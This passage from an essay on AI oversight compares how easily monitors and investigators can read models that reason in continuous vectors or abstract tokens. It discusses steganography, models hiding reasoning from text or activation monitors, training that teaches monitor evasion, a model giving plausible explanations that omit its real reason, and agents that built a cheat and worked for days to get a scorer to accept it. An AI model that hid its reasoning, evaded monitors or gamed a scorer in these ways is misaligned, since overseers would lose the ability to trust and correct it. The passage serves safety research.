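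Suppose, for example, that 1% of a model's runs involve sabotage and its text monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 90% of the sabotage, only about 0.1% of the runs it clears involve sabotage. If the model's words then change meaning and the monitor catches only 10%, the figure rises to about 0.9%, but a company that hasn't noticed the change will still believe it is 0.1%. A company that can't monitor its model's continuous thoughts faces a slightly higher risk, 1%, but has no reason to think the risk is lower.

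The argument applies to steganography, words that look normal but have changed meaning, and the text that a full-bandwidth transformer writes alongside its hidden states. It doesn't apply to abstract tokens, since nobody would mistake "C AE F" for an explanation.

Translating vectors into text can also give false assurance. The decoder for SIM-CoT can produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the question, and natural language autoencoders invent details. If a company displayed these translations as its model's reasoning, readers might trust them as much as ordinary text. Codes that come with a decoder carry the same risk.

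The practical evidence on whether today's readable text conceals messages is fairly reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned a base model either on another model's reasoning or on paraphrases of it. The two versions performed similarly, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the meaning, not the exact wording. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide messages in a way nobody could detect, and they expect that training a model specifically to do this would eventually succeed.

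Such a test could still miss a model that hides messages only on rare, important occasions. Occasional paraphrasing during a run wouldn't solve this, because the model could reason secretly and then state its conclusion in plain words, and the paraphrase would preserve that conclusion. Studies that Ferreira and colleagues cite also show that training against a monitor can teach models to evade it, whether the monitor reads text or activations.

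For now, missing reasoning seems to be a bigger problem than disguised reasoning. OpenAI found no steganography in Astra and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A short or empty chain of thought should at least make an overseer suspicious, but Astra gave plausible explanations that left out the real reason for an answer, and those omissions would be harder to notice.

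### Vectors that stay close to words

Continuous thoughts may be easier to translate than arbitrary codes if training keeps them close to words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank six kinds of reasoning step by how readable they expect them to be. From most to least readable, these are:

1. the chain of thought of a model trained to follow instructions
2. the drafts of a text diffusion model
3. the chain of thought of a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning
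4. soft-thinking blends
5. continuous thoughts
6. the ordinary hidden states inside a transformer

They don't assume that every continuous thought is unreadable. Vectors that were simply word embeddings learned from text would keep their human meanings, and training a vector to imitate such embeddings should also give it a human meaning. The ranking doesn't include abstract tokens, but we can reasonably infer that they would come below continuous thoughts that training had kept close to words.

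The published readings can't show which kind of opacity is worse, because few people have tried to read abstract tokens. Ferreira and colleagues' results for SIM-CoT suggest that a closer link to text doesn't guarantee better monitoring.

A more basic objection is that continuous thoughts are useful because they can carry more than words. Suppose an overseer tries to rebuild a thought $z$ from the eight word embeddings that fit it best:

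$$z = \sum_{v \in V_8} a_v\, e(v) + r$$

Here $V_8$ is the set of eight words, $a_v$ is the weight on word $v$, $e(v)$ is its embedding and $r$ is the remainder. The overseer can read the eight words and their weights but not $r$. If continuous thoughts outperform text because they carry more information, some of that information is probably in $r$. Training that rewards only correct answers creates no incentive to keep $r$ small.

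This doesn't have to be a problem in every design. DiffusionGemma, which learned to produce text at every revision, needed little beyond the eight most likely words at each position.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest setting aside some continuous thoughts and training them directly to support monitoring. Those thoughts might stay readable even if the others became unreadable, but a model could then do its most worrying reasoning in the unreadable ones.

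Developers can tie discrete codes to language as well. Each of Token Assorted's codes stands for a stretch of English, so they should be easier to translate than continuous thoughts learned through reinforcement learning alone. SIM-CoT's continuous thoughts should be easier to translate than Ramji and colleagues' discrete tokens. In both cases, the representation tied to text during training has the advantage, whether it is discrete or continuous.

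### Three overseers

Which kind is easier to oversee also depends on what the overseer can access. The rankings in the table are judgements based on the arguments above and on what each design lets an overseer do.

| Overseer | Easier kind | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only outputs | abstract tokens, slightly | the provider hides the tokens |
| Has the weights and activations | abstract tokens for testing steps, continuous thoughts tied to text for reading them | someone learns to translate the tokens, or further training changes the thoughts |
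| Investigates after an incident | abstract tokens, clearly | nobody kept the weights |

Customers and many outside auditors see only a model's outputs, so if it reasons in continuous thoughts, they get only the answer. With abstract tokens, they might also get the trace, which they could compare across runs or use to train a simple classifier. But the tokens would help them only a little, because they can't probe the hidden states or replay the run.

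Losing readable reasoning would hurt these overseers far more than getting the worse kind of opaque reasoning instead of the better one. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that only 0.5% of cases had an answer that admitted a misleading hint's influence and reasoning that didn't. Overseers who can no longer read the reasoning therefore can't expect the answer to make up for it. These overseers are also the most vulnerable to false assurance because they can't check the text against the hidden states, so misleading text could be worse for them than either opaque kind.

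Outsiders may learn more from testing what a model can do. Redwood Research proposes that companies measure how well their models perform without written reasoning and compare this with their overall ability. If a new design improves performance without written reasoning much more than past trends would predict from the model's overall ability, it may be allowing more hidden reasoning. The models would need substantial fine-tuning to show their full ability on these tests, so outside evaluators would need the company's cooperation.

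A developer's own safety team has the weights and activations, so it might detect a known behaviour about as well with either kind of reasoning. Abstract tokens would make it easier to find out which step caused an action, because the team can swap one token for another and record the exact change. The team would probably learn more about what the model was thinking about from continuous thoughts, if training had tied them to text.

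That last advantage may shrink in larger models. Sheffield and colleagues expect tools for reading hidden states to become less effective as models grow. They also expect models that can do a lot of opaque reasoning to think in less human ways, such as following several lines of thought at once. A single abstract token, unlike a continuous thought, doesn't have room for several detailed lines of thought. For a very capable model, a safety team might therefore be better off with the tokens, even if it could read only a small part of their meaning.

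After an incident, investigators most need to be able to reconstruct a particular run. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks they should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Abstract tokens make several of these tasks easier. A complete trace takes little space, so a company is more likely to have kept it. Investigators could, for example, restart the model after the fortieth token, sample a hundred continuations and count how many lead to the same attack. By repeating this at other points, they could estimate when the attack became likely.

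They couldn't count outcomes this way with continuous thoughts, because the model samples nothing while it reasons. Continuations created by adding noise might not resemble anything the model would normally produce.

Investigators could not learn much about motives from either kind. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole hacking test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. If the agents had reasoned in abstract tokens, investigators might notice that the traces changed around that time and search for similar traces in training. But they would have to infer the reason for the change from the agents' messages and actions.
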